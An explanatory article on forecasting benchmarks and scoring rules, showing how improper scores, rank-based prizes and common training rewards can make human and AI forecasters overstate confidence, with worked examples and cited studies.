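# Why committing to one outcome can beat calibrated forecasts on forecasting benchmarks

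## What forecasting benchmarks measure and what it means to win one

A forecasting benchmark is a standard set of questions about future events that researchers use to compare forecasters. Each entrant, human or machine, gives a probability for every event, and the organizers score the probabilities and rank the entrants once the outcomes are known. ForecastBench, a leading benchmark for AI systems, compares them with superforecasters, people with a record of unusually good results in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* listed several AI systems whose results were statistically indistinguishable from those of superforecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that in a separate contest on the forecasting platform Metaculus, ten professional forecasters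 finished ahead of a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, far too little to rule out luck. When margins are this small, rankings can depend on exactly what the contest rewards.

A forecasting benchmark can reward something other than good forecasting. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a forecaster in 2023 who has to answer a long list of questions about American politics in 2025. Many of the answers depend on the 2024 presidential election, which the forecaster regards as a coin toss. An honest forecaster would estimate each probability twice, once assuming a Republican win and once assuming a Democratic one, and average the two. The forecaster could instead pick a winner and answer every question as if that candidate were already in office. This strategy scores terribly half of the time, but when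 the pick is right, the answers all lean the right way together and score higher than anyone who averaged. Committing to one result therefore gives a much better chance of topping the benchmark, even though the forecaster has no idea who will win.

One of their sample questions, asked as of September 2024, is whether the US government would resume collecting student loan payments in 2025. The Biden administration had extended a pause on collections beyond what Congress required, so anyone who assumed a Republican win had a reason to give a high probability. That forecast would have scored well. According to the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *U.S. Department of Education to Resume Federal Student Loan Collections* (2025), the department announced in April 2025 that collections on defaulted loans would restart on 5 May.

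### From a question to a rank

An earlier question about the same loans has a complete public record. Metaculus' *By December 31, 2022, will the US federal government announce an extension* (2022) concerned the pause on repayments and opened on 14 November 2022. The question specifies a deadline, an actor and an act. It required only an announcement, so nobody had to wait to see whether the pause continued. The sample question about 2025 is looser. Collection on loans in default restarted that May, and a grader would have to decide whether this counts as "collecting student loan payments". Twenty-four people made forecasts on the 2022 question, and their combined estimate was 66%. Metaculus resolved it as Yes on 22 November.

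*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a benchmark that ranks AI systems on their probability forecasts. Every night, its software collects new questions from nine sources. Four are prediction markets and forecasting sites, including Metaculus, and the other five are databases used to fill in question templates on topics such as stock prices and armed conflict. Every other Sunday, the software draws a set of 1,000 questions, and teams have 24 hours to submit their systems' forecasts. While a market question is still open, each forecast's score is its squared distance from the crowd's estimate of the day before. Once the question resolves, the score becomes the squared distance from the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The leaderboard orders entrants by their average score.

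Suppose the 2022 loan question had gone through this process, with one model at 95% and another at 60%. With the crowd at 66%, the bold model's penalty would have been (0.95 − 0.66)² = 0.0841 and the cautious one's 0.0036. After the announcement, the bold model's penalty would have dropped to 0.0025 and the cautious one's would have risen to 0.16. If the government had let the pause lapse, the penalties would have been 0.9025 and 0.36. One question in a thousand hardly moves an average, but bold forecasts change a model's rank when many of them prove right together, which the election can cause.

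### Four measures and one small set of forecasts

The Brier score is the squared difference between forecast and outcome, (f − o)² for a forecast f and an outcome o. Lower is better. A perfect forecast scores 0, a perfectly wrong one scores 1, and a forecaster who answers 50% on every question gets 0.25 on each. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Higher is better, and the best possible score is 0. The score has no lower limit, so a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens scores minus infinity.

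Threshold accuracy, a cruder measure, is the share of questions on which the forecast was on the correct side of 50%. Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. For example, if a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the events they gave about a 70% chance should happen.

Suppose four forecasters answer the same five questions, and each gives a single probability for all five events. Four of the five events happen.

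| Forecast on every question | Average Brier score (lower is better) | Average logarithmic score (higher is better) | Threshold accuracy | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.2225 | −0.638 | 80% | 25 points |
| 80% | 0.1600 | −0.500 | 80% | 0 points |
| 95% | 0.1825 | −0.640 | 80% | 15 points |
| 100% | 0.2000 | −∞ | 80% | 20 points |

Threshold accuracy gives all four forecasters the same score because, as *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) points out, it treats forecasts of 55% and 95% as the same yes-or-no prediction. The Brier and logarithmic scores both rank the 80% forecaster first but order the others differently. The Brier score puts the timid forecaster last, behind even the one who claimed certainty and was wrong once. The logarithmic score puts the timid forecaster second, narrowly ahead of the third, and the certain one last, because a single wrong forecast made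 with certainty receives an infinite penalty.

Calibration is part of what the Brier score measures. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, describes the standard way to split the average score into three parts after grouping forecasts by stated probability. The score equals the uncertainty of the events, which is the same for every forecaster, plus the calibration error, minus the resolution. The calibration error is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the observed frequency in each group. The resolution is large when the forecaster separates likely events from unlikely ones. In the table, the uncertainty is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 and the resolution is zero because no forecaster separated likely events from unlikely ones, so the scores differ only in calibration error. The 95% forecaster's calibration error is 0.15² = 0.0225, which is exactly how far that forecaster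 trails the leader.

Good calibration alone is a poor guide to skill, though. Paleka and colleagues imagine a conclave of 100 cardinals and a question about each one's chance of becoming pope. A forecaster who gives every cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated but uninformative. Another gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and about 0.5% to each of the others. This forecaster is less well calibrated, because one in five of the front-runners wins and the forecast implied one in ten. But the second forecast is more useful, and it gets a better Brier score (about 0.0085, against 0.0099 for the first) because the gain in resolution (0.0019) outweighs the calibration error (0.0005).

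"Accuracy" can mean either threshold accuracy or forecast quality in general, whatever the measure. The Forecasting Research Institute uses the general sense when it writes of "superforecaster-level accuracy". The two are easy to confuse because ForecastBench now publishes its scores as percentages. Its Brier Index is (1 − √(average Brier score)) × 100%, and superforecasters scored 70.6% when the benchmark adopted it, which does not mean that they called 70.6% of the questions correctly. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds warn against that reading in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, using the example of a forecaster who says 51% for everything that happens and 49% for everything that does not. This forecaster has a threshold accuracy of 100% and a Brier Index of 51%.

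### Why honesty gives the best Brier score on average

Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability p and reports r. With probability p the event happens, and the penalty is (1 − r)². With probability 1 − p it does not, and the penalty is r². The expected penalty is therefore

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p − 2pr + r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)².

The report r affects only the last term, which is zero when r = p and otherwise worsens the forecaster's expected score by (r − p)². Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, calls the remaining term, p(1 − p), "irreducible randomness". It would be part of the expected score even for a forecaster who knew the true probabilities.

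A score is proper if no report has a better expected score than the honest one, and strictly proper if no other report ties with it. The Brier and logarithmic scores are both strictly proper. If a forecaster believes an event has probability p and reports r, the expected logarithmic score is p ln r + (1 − p) ln(1 − r), which is highest only at r = p. Threshold accuracy is proper but not strictly proper, since a forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely gets the same expected score by reporting 51%, 70% or 100%.

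Someone who believes 70% and reports 80% adds only 0.01 per question to an unavoidable expected penalty of 0.21, while claiming certainty adds 0.09. The proof also covers any number of questions, related or unrelated, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. So a forecaster who bets on an election result worsens their expected score on every question where the bet moves their answer away from the honest average. But a leaderboard ranks forecasters by their actual scores, which can differ from their expected scores.

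### The best average and the best chance of winning

Go back to the five questions, and suppose that each event really did have an 80% chance, independently of the others. The forecaster at 80% has an expected Brier score of 0.16, and the one at 100% has an expected score of 0.20. Win probability, the chance of finishing first, is a different quantity. All five events happen about 33% of the time, and then the forecaster who claimed certainty has a perfect score and first place. Exactly four happen about 41% of the time, and then the 80% forecaster wins. (The timid forecaster takes the other 26%, when three or fewer happen, and the one at 95% never wins.)

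In this field, an honest forecaster still has the best chance of winning. If two more honest forecasters join and also say 80%, all three tie for first whenever exactly four events happen. Nobody's expected score changes, but if the organizers break ties by lot, each honest forecaster now wins about 14% of the time, while the one who claimed certainty still wins 33%.

MacKay explains that a proper score encourages honest forecasts only if the reward increases linearly with the score. A weather forecaster's bonus, for example, should be proportional to the score, because a bonus for passing a threshold gives the forecaster a reason to misreport. A prize for first place also depends on passing a threshold, which is set by the rivals' scores.

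A firm forecast can thus be rewarded for two separate reasons: the score itself may favour firm answers on average, or the reward may depend on rank rather than on score. Real platforms have had both faults. Sempere and Lawsen found in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* that the scoring rule of one site, Good Judgment Open, was not proper. Metaculus tournaments paid money to the top few places, which gave contestants a reason to distort their probabilities. Each fault needs its own fix, because a strictly proper score does not remove the incentive to aim for a top prize, and paying everyone in proportion to their score does not help if the score is improper.

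Less accurate forecasters can win a tournament by luck, without meaning to gamble. Aldous simulated tournaments of 100 questions and 300 contestants, close to the 274 bots in Wilson's results. The contestants ranged from perfect knowledge of the true probabilities to typical errors of 30 percentage points. Each contestant's forecasts missed by a fixed amount, up or down at random, with no strategy. The winner was most often around the 100th most accurate of the 300, and the best forecasters never won. The best forecasters gave nearly identical answers and so got nearly identical scores. The less accurate ones varied more, and among so many, a few were bound to err towards the actual outcomes. If all 100 events are fair coin tosses, a perfect forecaster scores exactly 25 in total, where lower is better. A forecaster who says 40% or 60% at random has an expected score of 26, but about a 15%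 chance of scoring below 25.

It is uncertain how far this result carries over to real contests. When Aldous made the whole field worse, with errors from 15 to 45 points, better forecasters won more often, though by less than one might expect. The simulation also treats every error as independent, but Aldous acknowledges that contestants who read the same evidence tend to err in the same direction. That would make the field less varied and lucky winners rarer. Errors that repeat from question to question should have the opposite effect. A model that overestimates one party's chances will do so on every question that depends on the election, so its total score will vary much more than if its errors were independent.

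Developers can select for a lucky lean without meaning to. They often compare versions of a system on a backtest, a test on past events in which the system gets only information from before they happened, and keep the version with the best score. If the versions lean in different directions on an election, the one they keep will tend to be one that leaned towards the winner, even if nobody noticed the lean. Paleka and colleagues call this a winner's curse, because the top score among many probably overstates the ability of the system that earned it. They add that exploiting a benchmark in this way "is not necessarily adversarial" and can follow from ordinary attempts to improve a result. They considered it unclear whether the language models of 2025 leaned consistently enough to benefit.

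## Scores that favour a firm answer on average

Under the Brier score, forecasters who commit to one outcome, or lean towards it more than their beliefs justify, worsen their expected score, though they may still get lucky. Other scores don't have this penalty, and some give an overconfident report a better expected score than an honest one. Under those scores, forecasters have a reason to exaggerate even if they aren't trying to finish first.

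### Absolute error, threshold accuracy and single answers

Absolute error is the plain distance between forecast and outcome, |f − o|. A forecaster who says 80% is off by 0.2 if the event happens and by 0.8 if it does not. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes the same rule from the other end, as a score equal to the probability the forecaster gave to the correct outcome. It looks reasonable, since forecasts closer to the truth do better, but it is not proper. For a belief p and a report r, the expected error is

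p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r = p + r(1 − 2p).

The expected Brier score includes the term (r − p)², so it is lowest when the forecaster reports p. Expected absolute error instead changes linearly with r, so the best report is 100% for anyone who thinks the event more likely than not and 0% for anyone who thinks it less likely. For example, someone who believes the probability is 60% has an expected error of 0.48 if they report 60% and 0.40 if they report 100%.

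Adding questions makes this worse. Suppose two forecasters predict a series of independent events that each have a 60% chance of happening. One says 60% every time and the other says 100%. The certain forecaster gains 0.4 on the calibrated one for each event that happens, loses 0.4 for each that does not, and finishes ahead overall if more than half of the events happen. The chance of that is 63% with ten questions and 97% with a hundred. Under the Brier score, the certain forecaster would need more than 80% of the events to happen, which becomes less likely as the number of questions grows.

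Absolute error also reduces the penalty for betting on an election. If an event has a 90% chance under a Republican win and a 30% chance under a Democratic win, and each party is equally likely to win, the honest forecast is 60%. A forecaster who commits to one winner reports 90% or 30%, and either report adds 0.09 to the expected Brier score. Under absolute error, the expected error is 0.42 for the Republican bet and 0.54 for the Democratic bet. These average 0.48, the same as the expected error of the honest forecast. Picking a winner by coin toss therefore doesn't raise the expected absolute error, and picking the Republicans lowers it, because that moves the forecast further above 50%.

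Threshold accuracy is more neutral, since exaggerating a forecast doesn't change the score. In the election example, the Republican bet leaves expected accuracy at 60%, because 60% and 90% are both above 50%. The Democratic bet moves the answer to 30%, which is below 50%, and cuts expected accuracy to 40%.

Some forecasting questions need an answer other than yes or no. One example, from *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025), is who will be confirmed as prime minister of Ukraine by 17 July 2025. The forecaster gives a name, and a language model checks whether it matches the right one, Yulia Svyrydenko. If a right answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, the best response is the most likely name, whether its chance is 95% or 15%. "I don't know" earns 0, so any guess with some chance of being right does better on average.

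Single-answer grading requires a firm answer to each question, but it does not favour betting on one version of the future. Suppose the election is again a coin toss, and the questions are about who will hold two government posts next spring. For the first post, the incumbent has a 90% chance of staying if the Democrats win, and the favourite to take over has a 60% chance if the Republicans win. For the second, the leading Republican candidate has an 80% chance under a Republican president, and the leading Democrat has a 50% chance under a Democratic one. Halving each number gives the overall chances. The best pair of answers is the incumbent (45%) and the Republican candidate (40%), for an expected 0.85 correct answers, although the two can never both be right. Choosing both answers to fit the same party's victory gives an expected 0.70, whichever party it is. It is the only way to get both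 questions right, which helps a forecaster's rank but not their average score.

### A Brier score that depends on when the question closes

A score can contain the Brier formula and still be improper. On Good Judgment Open, people can update their forecasts while a question is open. The rule that Sempere and Lawsen analysed averages a person's Brier score over time and multiplies it by their participation rate, the share of the question's duration for which they had a forecast in place. This causes a problem when a question ends early. If a question that could have run for 100 days resolves after 10, someone who forecast throughout those 10 days counts as having participated 100% of the time, not 10%. Their early forecasts then make up the whole score, though they would have been a small part of it had the question run its full length.

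In their main example, a question can stay open for a year. There is a 10% chance that the event happens within two weeks and closes the question. Otherwise it never happens, and the question resolves as No at the end of the year. A forecaster reports r for the first two weeks and 0% afterwards. If the event happens, the two weeks are the whole life of the question and the penalty is (1 − r)². If it does not, they are 2/52 of its life and the penalty is (2/52)r². The expected penalty is

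0.1(1 − r)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × r²,

which is lowest at r = 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.0346), or about 74%. The honest report of 10% has an expected penalty of 0.081, against 0.026 for 74%. Nobody has to gamble on rank to prefer the second number.

More generally, if the forecaster believes the event has probability t, and the event would end the question after a fraction f of its full term, the best early report is t / (t + (1 − t)f). Sempere and Lawsen also give an extreme case, a 1% belief in an event that would happen on the first day of a two-year question, and calculate a best report of 99.86%. Their calculation uses 1 where it should use 0.01, and the correct figure is about 88%. Their larger point still holds, because the best report approaches 100% as f shrinks, however unlikely the event.

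The distortion favours Yes early on in questions about whether something will happen before a deadline, but it doesn't reward bold forecasts in general. A forecaster who starts at 60% and knows the event can only happen in the first half of the period does best by extremizing to 75%, which lowers the expected penalty from 0.168 to 0.150. In the first example, the same rule moves a confident 10% to the opposite side of 50%.

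There is a little evidence that forecasters respond to this incentive. On a question about whether Prayut Chan-o-cha would cease to be prime minister of Thailand by April 2021, the crowd's initial probability on Good Judgment Open was much higher than Sempere and Lawsen thought reasonable. They doubt that anyone exaggerated deliberately, and suggest that forecasters can learn to exaggerate by treating scores as feedback. But this is one question, and the early forecasters may have sincerely expected him to leave office.

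Good Judgment, the company behind the site, told Sempere and Lawsen that it already knew about the flaw in the scoring rule. It had raised the matter with IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, during the tournament in which its superforecasters became known, but the other participants had voted to keep the rule. The company's in-house platform for superforecasters uses a proper score. Good Judgment's winning method in the tournament included extremizing the crowd's forecast, for instance by moving it from 70% to 85%, and an improper score may have made that step look better than it was. Sempere and Lawsen think the effect was probably small. Even if the improper score gave Good Judgment an advantage of 10% to 20%, that would not overturn its reported lead of 35% to 72% over the other research teams.

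Dividing by the question's full term, even when it closes early, fixes this. A question that closes after two weeks of a possible 52 would count for 2/52 of a full question, whatever the outcome. Both parts of the expected penalty then shrink by the same factor, and the best report returns to 10%. Metaculus made this change in 2021, which confused some new users, who were surprised to earn so little on questions that resolved early.

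It is unclear whether Good Judgment Open still uses the flawed rule. Cultivate Labs, which supplied the site's software, also ran a now-closed platform for the think tank RAND. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2024) describes leaderboards based on a relative Brier score, which measures accuracy against the crowd, but not how the score treats a question that closes early. Comparing forecasters with the crowd would not remove the flaw, because a forecaster cannot improve their result by changing the crowd's score.

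Similar averages are common in research. *Individual foresight* (Schuler, Murmann and colleagues, 2025) lists 22 publications on human forecasting, 19 of which scored people by a plain average of their daily Brier scores, starting from their first forecast. When questions can close early, such an average gives the early days extra weight in the same way. It also rewards people for waiting to forecast, since forecasting usually gets easier as information comes in. Schuler and colleagues propose strictly proper alternatives that give later errors more weight.

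### What happens when the score becomes a training reward

People may overlook a flaw in a score or decide not to exploit it. Reinforcement learning is more likely to exploit it, because it adjusts a model to raise its average reward. If a score favours exaggeration on average, training on it pushes the model towards exaggeration, whether or not anyone intended that.

The experiments below use variants of group relative policy optimization. The model answers the same question several times, and the program gives each answer a reward. It then compares each reward with the group's average and adjusts the model to make the better answers more likely. Most training of this kind uses single-answer grading, which gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, with no penalty for misplaced confidence.

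In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) compared this right-or-wrong reward with one that also depends on the model's stated confidence. The questions had known answers, so this tested question answering, not forecasting. The researchers used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and 20,000 questions that require facts from more than one paragraph. In two-thirds of the examples, they removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure.

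The model trained on right-or-wrong rewards was correct 63.0% of the time, up from 39.7% before training. Its calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and the share of correct answers, was 0.37. This equals its error rate, as one would expect from a model that claims near certainty every time. Its Brier score was also 0.37, and its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, both of which are consistent with this explanation. With the combined reward, accuracy was 62.1% and calibration error fell to 0.03.

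On six other sets of questions, right-or-wrong training raised the calibration error from 0.40 to 0.46, while the combined reward lowered it to 0.21. The right-or-wrong model never had to state a confidence during training, so its result shows the effect of a reward that ignores confidence rather than one that favours exaggeration. As another fix, Damani and colleagues trained a second model to judge how likely the first one's answers were to be right. This cut the calibration error on the original task to 0.07, but the error was higher on the other sets, at 0.24, and the method requires two large models.

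The combined reward is 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared error of the stated confidence. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states confidence q, the expected reward is 2pq − q². This is highest when q = p, where it equals p². Because p² rises with p, the model does best by choosing the likeliest answer and honestly stating its confidence in it.

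The logarithmic score, though strictly proper, can instead favour a deliberately wrong answer when it is added to a reward for correctness. Suppose the model's best answer has a 50% chance of being right. With an honest confidence, the expected reward is 0.5 for correctness and −0.69 for the logarithmic score, or −0.19 in total. The model would do better to give an absurd answer with a confidence of 0%, which earns 0. Properness guarantees an honest confidence in whatever answer the model gives, but not a sensible answer. Damani and colleagues prove that a bounded proper score, given a suitable weight, avoids this problem.

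### Training on real forecasts

Chandak and colleagues made the same comparison in forecasting. They used language models to write about 52,000 open-ended questions from news articles, and trained Qwen3-8B, another small open model, to give one answer and a probability. They gave the model only articles published at least a month before the question resolved, so that the articles would not reveal the outcome.

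Chandak and colleagues compared three training rewards on 207 validation questions about events reported in July 2025. The first depended only on whether the answer was correct. The second was the formula from Damani and colleagues, which Chandak and colleagues call a Brier score although it includes a reward for being correct. The third was the second plus a further point for a correct answer. Training on accuracy alone produced a negative average Brier score, worse than the zero a model would get by giving every answer a probability of 0%. The second reward improved accuracy and calibration, and the third gave the highest accuracy with a Brier score as good as the second's.

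The second reward, though proper, also had a weakness. The model trained on it answered "Unknown" with a confidence near zero in about 40% of samples. An honest guess with a 5% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.05² = 0.0025, hardly more than the zero for giving up, so training barely favoured looking for a plausible answer over giving up. With the extra point for a correct answer, the same guess has an expected reward of 0.0525, and the "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%. The extra point does not depend on the stated confidence, so the model still maximises its expected reward by reporting its true probability. Rewarding accuracy therefore helped on hard questions, provided that a proper score governed the probability.

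Even a proper reward can favour a model that leans towards one outcome in training and happens to be right, much as picking the best version on a backtest can. If hundreds of training questions depend on the same election, the model may learn who won instead of learning to forecast. Paleka and colleagues warn that when a model trains on dated questions, one question can also give away the answer to another. For example, a question about who won an election can reveal who won the primaries. Chandak and colleagues found no notable difference between training in date order and in random order. They also held back their final test, on events from May to August 2025, until the end, so a model that had only memorized earlier results would be less likely to do well on it.

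In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (August 2026), Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues asked whether the choice among proper rewards matters. They trained five versions of GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model, each with a different strictly proper score as the reward. All five had the same settings, number of training steps and 7,076 yes-or-no training questions. Another 965 questions were used for testing. The questions came from news between July 2024 and January 2026 and were about events 7 to 90 days ahead. The model made five forecasts for every test question.

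Besides the Brier and logarithmic scores, they used the spherical score, which divides the probability given to the actual outcome by √(r² + (1 − r)²), where r is the forecast. The other two scores came from the beta family, whose two parameters set the probabilities at which errors are penalised most. Beta(2,8) puts most of the weight on low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) puts it near 50%.

| Training reward | Brier score (lower is better) | Calibration error (lower is better) |
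|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.186 | 0.110 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 |
| Logarithmic | 0.165 | 0.043 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.045 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.095 |

The best trained model beat a constant forecast by more than twice as much as the original model did. Because 28.5% of the test events happened, a forecaster who answered 28.5% every time would have scored 0.204. The original model beat that score by 0.018, and the best trained model beat it by 0.039. The 95% confidence interval for the Brier-trained model's gain over the original runs from 0.012 to 0.031.

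The ranking of the best two is much less certain. The main comparison trained each version only once, and the Brier reward produced the better Brier score by 0.0005. When Turtel and colleagues trained these two versions three times each, the logarithmic reward had a slightly better average Brier score, 0.1651 against 0.1662, and a better average calibration error, 0.043 against 0.066. By the study's statistical estimates, the Brier-trained models still made better use of relevant information in the reruns, and the log-trained models were still less biased and more consistent.

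Beta(8,8) may have produced a weak result because, although it is strictly proper, its penalties barely change except around 50%. If a forecaster moves from 90% to 99% and the event doesn't happen, the penalty rises by less than a ten-thousandth of the maximum, compared with 17% of the maximum under the Brier score. Near 0% and 100%, Beta(8,8) is therefore almost the same as threshold accuracy, and it gives a model in training hardly any signal that its forecasts are too extreme. The experiment did not test this explanation, and the models also differed in how much they wrote, with the Beta(8,8) model producing about seven times as many tokens (pieces of text) as the spherical one. Turtel and colleagues also did not include a right-or-wrong reward, so the evidence against that reward comes from the other two experiments.

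### How a training program can undo a proper score

Group relative training usually subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how far the rewards spread. Turtel and colleagues left out the division because it makes how strongly each forecast affects training depend on which other forecasts happened to be in the group, instead of on the scoring rule's scale. They also dropped a common penalty for drifting from the original model, which would have mixed forecast quality with a preference for staying close to that model.

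Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening, and a model makes two forecasts, 10% and 2%. If the event does not happen, the 2% forecast has the better Brier score by 0.0096. If it does happen, the 10% forecast is better by 0.1504. Weighted by the chances of 90% and 10%, the 10% forecast is better on average by 0.0064, as it should be.

When there are only two rewards, dividing by the standard deviation always gives the better forecast +1 and the worse one −1, whatever the gap between them. The 2% forecast gets +1 nine times out of ten and −1 otherwise, so training pushes the model towards 2%, and then further towards 0%. A rare large loss no longer counts for more than a frequent small gain. In effect, this turns the Brier score into absolute error. The same happens in larger groups when the forecasts lie close together.

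Chandak and colleagues also omitted the division, but did so because it can make training unstable when the rewards in a group are nearly equal. A developer who uses a strictly proper reward but keeps the division, as is standard, can still train a model to exaggerate its confidence.

### The case for accuracy

An accuracy of 72% needs no explanation, while a Brier score of 0.165 means little to most readers. Both measures need a baseline, but it is easier to forget this with accuracy. The 72% is less informative than it sounds, because answering No to every question in the test set that Turtel and colleagues used would have been right 71.5% of the time.

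Paleka and colleagues object that Brier scores give too much weight to questions with a high base rate, where the event is common. Threshold accuracy is a poor remedy because it captures almost none of the differences between forecasters on rare events.

A better argument for accuracy is that it suits open-ended questions. It is impractical to ask for a probability for every person who might become a prime minister or every company in which a government might buy a stake, because nobody can list them all. Scoring accuracy requires only a name and a way to check it. Chandak and colleagues used one language model as the grader in training and another in evaluation. The two graders agreed on about 97% of answers, and in manual checks they were right at least 95% of the time.

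However, the same check works just as well when the forecaster attaches a probability to the answer, and the organizers can then apply the formula that Chandak and colleagues used. The formula still loses some information because it treats every other answer as having a probability of zero. A forecaster who gives the winner 35% and a rival 40% must name the rival, and gets no credit for the 35%. Single-answer accuracy ignores both that information and the stated confidence.

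The choice of score can change which model ranks first. On Chandak and colleagues' own test of 302 open-ended questions, their trained 8B model had a better Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B but was somewhat less accurate than several larger models. On 86 questions from another benchmark, FutureX, the model had the best accuracy by a wide margin, but its Brier score was only close to the best.

Accuracy is a fair measure when the user has to choose one answer, all mistakes are equally bad, and nobody will use the probability for anything else. But a town might reasonably evacuate at a 10% risk of flooding, and threshold accuracy gives the same score to a forecaster who says 5% as to one who says 40%.

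## Why a proper score stops working when only the top rank counts

Exaggerating a forecast worsens its expected Brier score but can raise the chance of winning. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues show this with two forecasters and one event in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021). One forecaster believes the event is 80% likely, the other 90%, and whoever gets the better score wins the only prize.

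Suppose one forecaster thinks an event is 80% likely, another thinks it is 90% likely, and both report honestly. The first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which they think is 20% likely. If they report anything above 90% instead, they win whenever the event happens, which they think is 80% likely. Reporting 91% quadruples their estimated chance of winning and adds only 0.0121 to an expected penalty of 0.16.

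The forecaster at 90% can anticipate this and report a higher number. Neither has a reason to stop until both report 100%. They then tie whether or not the event happens, and each wins half the time if the organizers break ties by lot. A forecaster who went back to a lower number would win only if the event didn't happen, which one considers 20% likely and the other 10%. So both report a certainty they don't have, and the organizers can't tell who had the higher estimate.

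Adding a third forecaster can leave an honest one with no chance of winning. Frongillo (2022) gives the example of three forecasters who believe 10%, 50% and 90%. If all three report their beliefs honestly, the one who says 50% never wins, because one of the others is always closer to the outcome. Reporting 0% or 100% instead gives that forecaster an even chance of winning.

Adding questions does not necessarily help either. Witkowski and colleagues describe a contest of any length in which everyone answers 50% on every question except the last. On the last question, one forecaster believes the probability is 80%, and all the rivals report something between 80% and 90%. Everyone ties on the other questions, so the forecaster's chance of winning is again 20% with an honest report and 80% with a report of 100%. A different proper score would not change this. Witkowski and colleagues also prove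 that no rule that picks the winner without using chance can always make honesty strictly the best choice.

### Caring about both score and rank

Most forecasters presumably care about both accuracy and rank. Lichtendahl and Winkler modelled this in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (2007). Two forecasters predict one event, and each receives a payment based on a proper score, plus a bonus for beating the other. The bonus can be a prize or just the satisfaction of winning, and a single parameter sets how much it matters. Lichtendahl and Winkler analysed competition against both honest and competitive rivals, and found that a forecaster who wants to beat a rival should typically exaggerate towards 0% or 100%.

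A simplified version shows how the size of the bonus affects the report. Suppose a share w of the reward depends on winning and the rest on the score, which is 1 minus the Brier penalty. The forecaster knows nothing about the rival and considers every report from 0% to 100% equally likely, whatever the outcome. A report of r then beats the rival with probability r if the event happens and 1 − r if it doesn't. For a belief p, the expected reward is

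(1 − w)[1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)²] + w[pr + (1 − p)(1 − r)],

which is highest at

r = p + w(2p − 1) / (2(1 − w)),

or at 0% or 100% if the formula goes past them.

If winning makes up a fifth of the reward, a forecaster who thinks an event has a 60% chance should report 62.5%, and one who thinks it has an 80% chance should report 87.5%. Anyone who puts the chance at 90% or more should report 100%. If only winning matters, everyone who thinks the event more likely than not should report 100%. The same is true under absolute error, because the expected error and the chance of beating this rival both change linearly with the report.

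Taken at face value, these reports would make the forecasters look overconfident, because events they gave 87.5% would happen only 80% of the time. Lichtendahl and Winkler point out that competition can make well-calibrated forecasters look this way, and they show that a decision maker who understands the incentive can correct for it. In the simplified version, anyone who knows that w is a fifth can work back from 87.5% to 80%. But the correction fails at the extremes, where a report of 100% could come from any belief between 90% and 100%.

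In the first example, where the rival is known to forecast 90%, moving from 80% to 91% lowers the expected score by 0.0121 but raises the chance of winning by 0.6. The move therefore increases the expected reward once the bonus for winning makes up about 2% of the reward.

### Why a worse average can give a better chance

Across many questions, bolder forecasts worsen the average total score but also make it more variable. A forecaster who has to beat a very good total may gain more from the extra variation than they lose from the worse average.

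Suppose that a forecaster answers n independent questions, each with a true probability p, and reports r on all of them. The total Brier penalty has a mean of

μ = n[p(1 − p) + (r − p)²]

and a standard deviation of

s = √n × |2r − 1| × √(p(1 − p)).

When n is large, the total is roughly normally distributed, so a forecaster who needs a total below B wins with probability about Φ((B − μ)/s). Here Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z.

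Suppose there are 100 questions, each with a true probability of 60%, and winning requires a total penalty below 22. An honest forecaster who knows the true probability has an expected penalty of 24. Such a threshold is realistic in a large field. Aldous estimated that with 300 contestants and 100 fair coin tosses, the winner would score around 23, two points better than a forecaster who knew every true probability.

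| Report on every question | Mean total penalty | Standard deviation | Events that must happen | Chance of a total below 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25.0 | 0 | (cannot win) | 0% |
| 60% | 24.0 | 0.98 | 71 | 1.5% |
| 67% | 24.5 | 1.67 | 68 | 6.2% |
| 80% | 28.0 | 2.94 | 71 | 1.5% |
| 100% | 40.0 | 4.90 | 79 | Under 0.01% |

The chances in the last column are exact. The formula gives 2.1% for the honest report and 6.7% for the report of 67%, which are slightly too high but get the comparison right. Exaggerating by seven points roughly quadruples the chance of winning. At 80%, the extra penalty cancels the whole advantage, and claiming certainty is far worse than honesty. So when the questions are independent, a moderate exaggeration can be the best way to win.

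Small exaggerations barely worsen the mean total, because the increase depends on the square of the change. Moving from 60% to 61% adds only 0.01 to the mean but raises the standard deviation by a tenth, from 0.98 to 1.08. Whenever the bar is better than the forecaster's expected total, some exaggeration of this kind improves the chance of clearing it. If the forecaster expects to clear the bar comfortably, extra variation makes a miss more likely, and moving slightly towards 50% helps instead.

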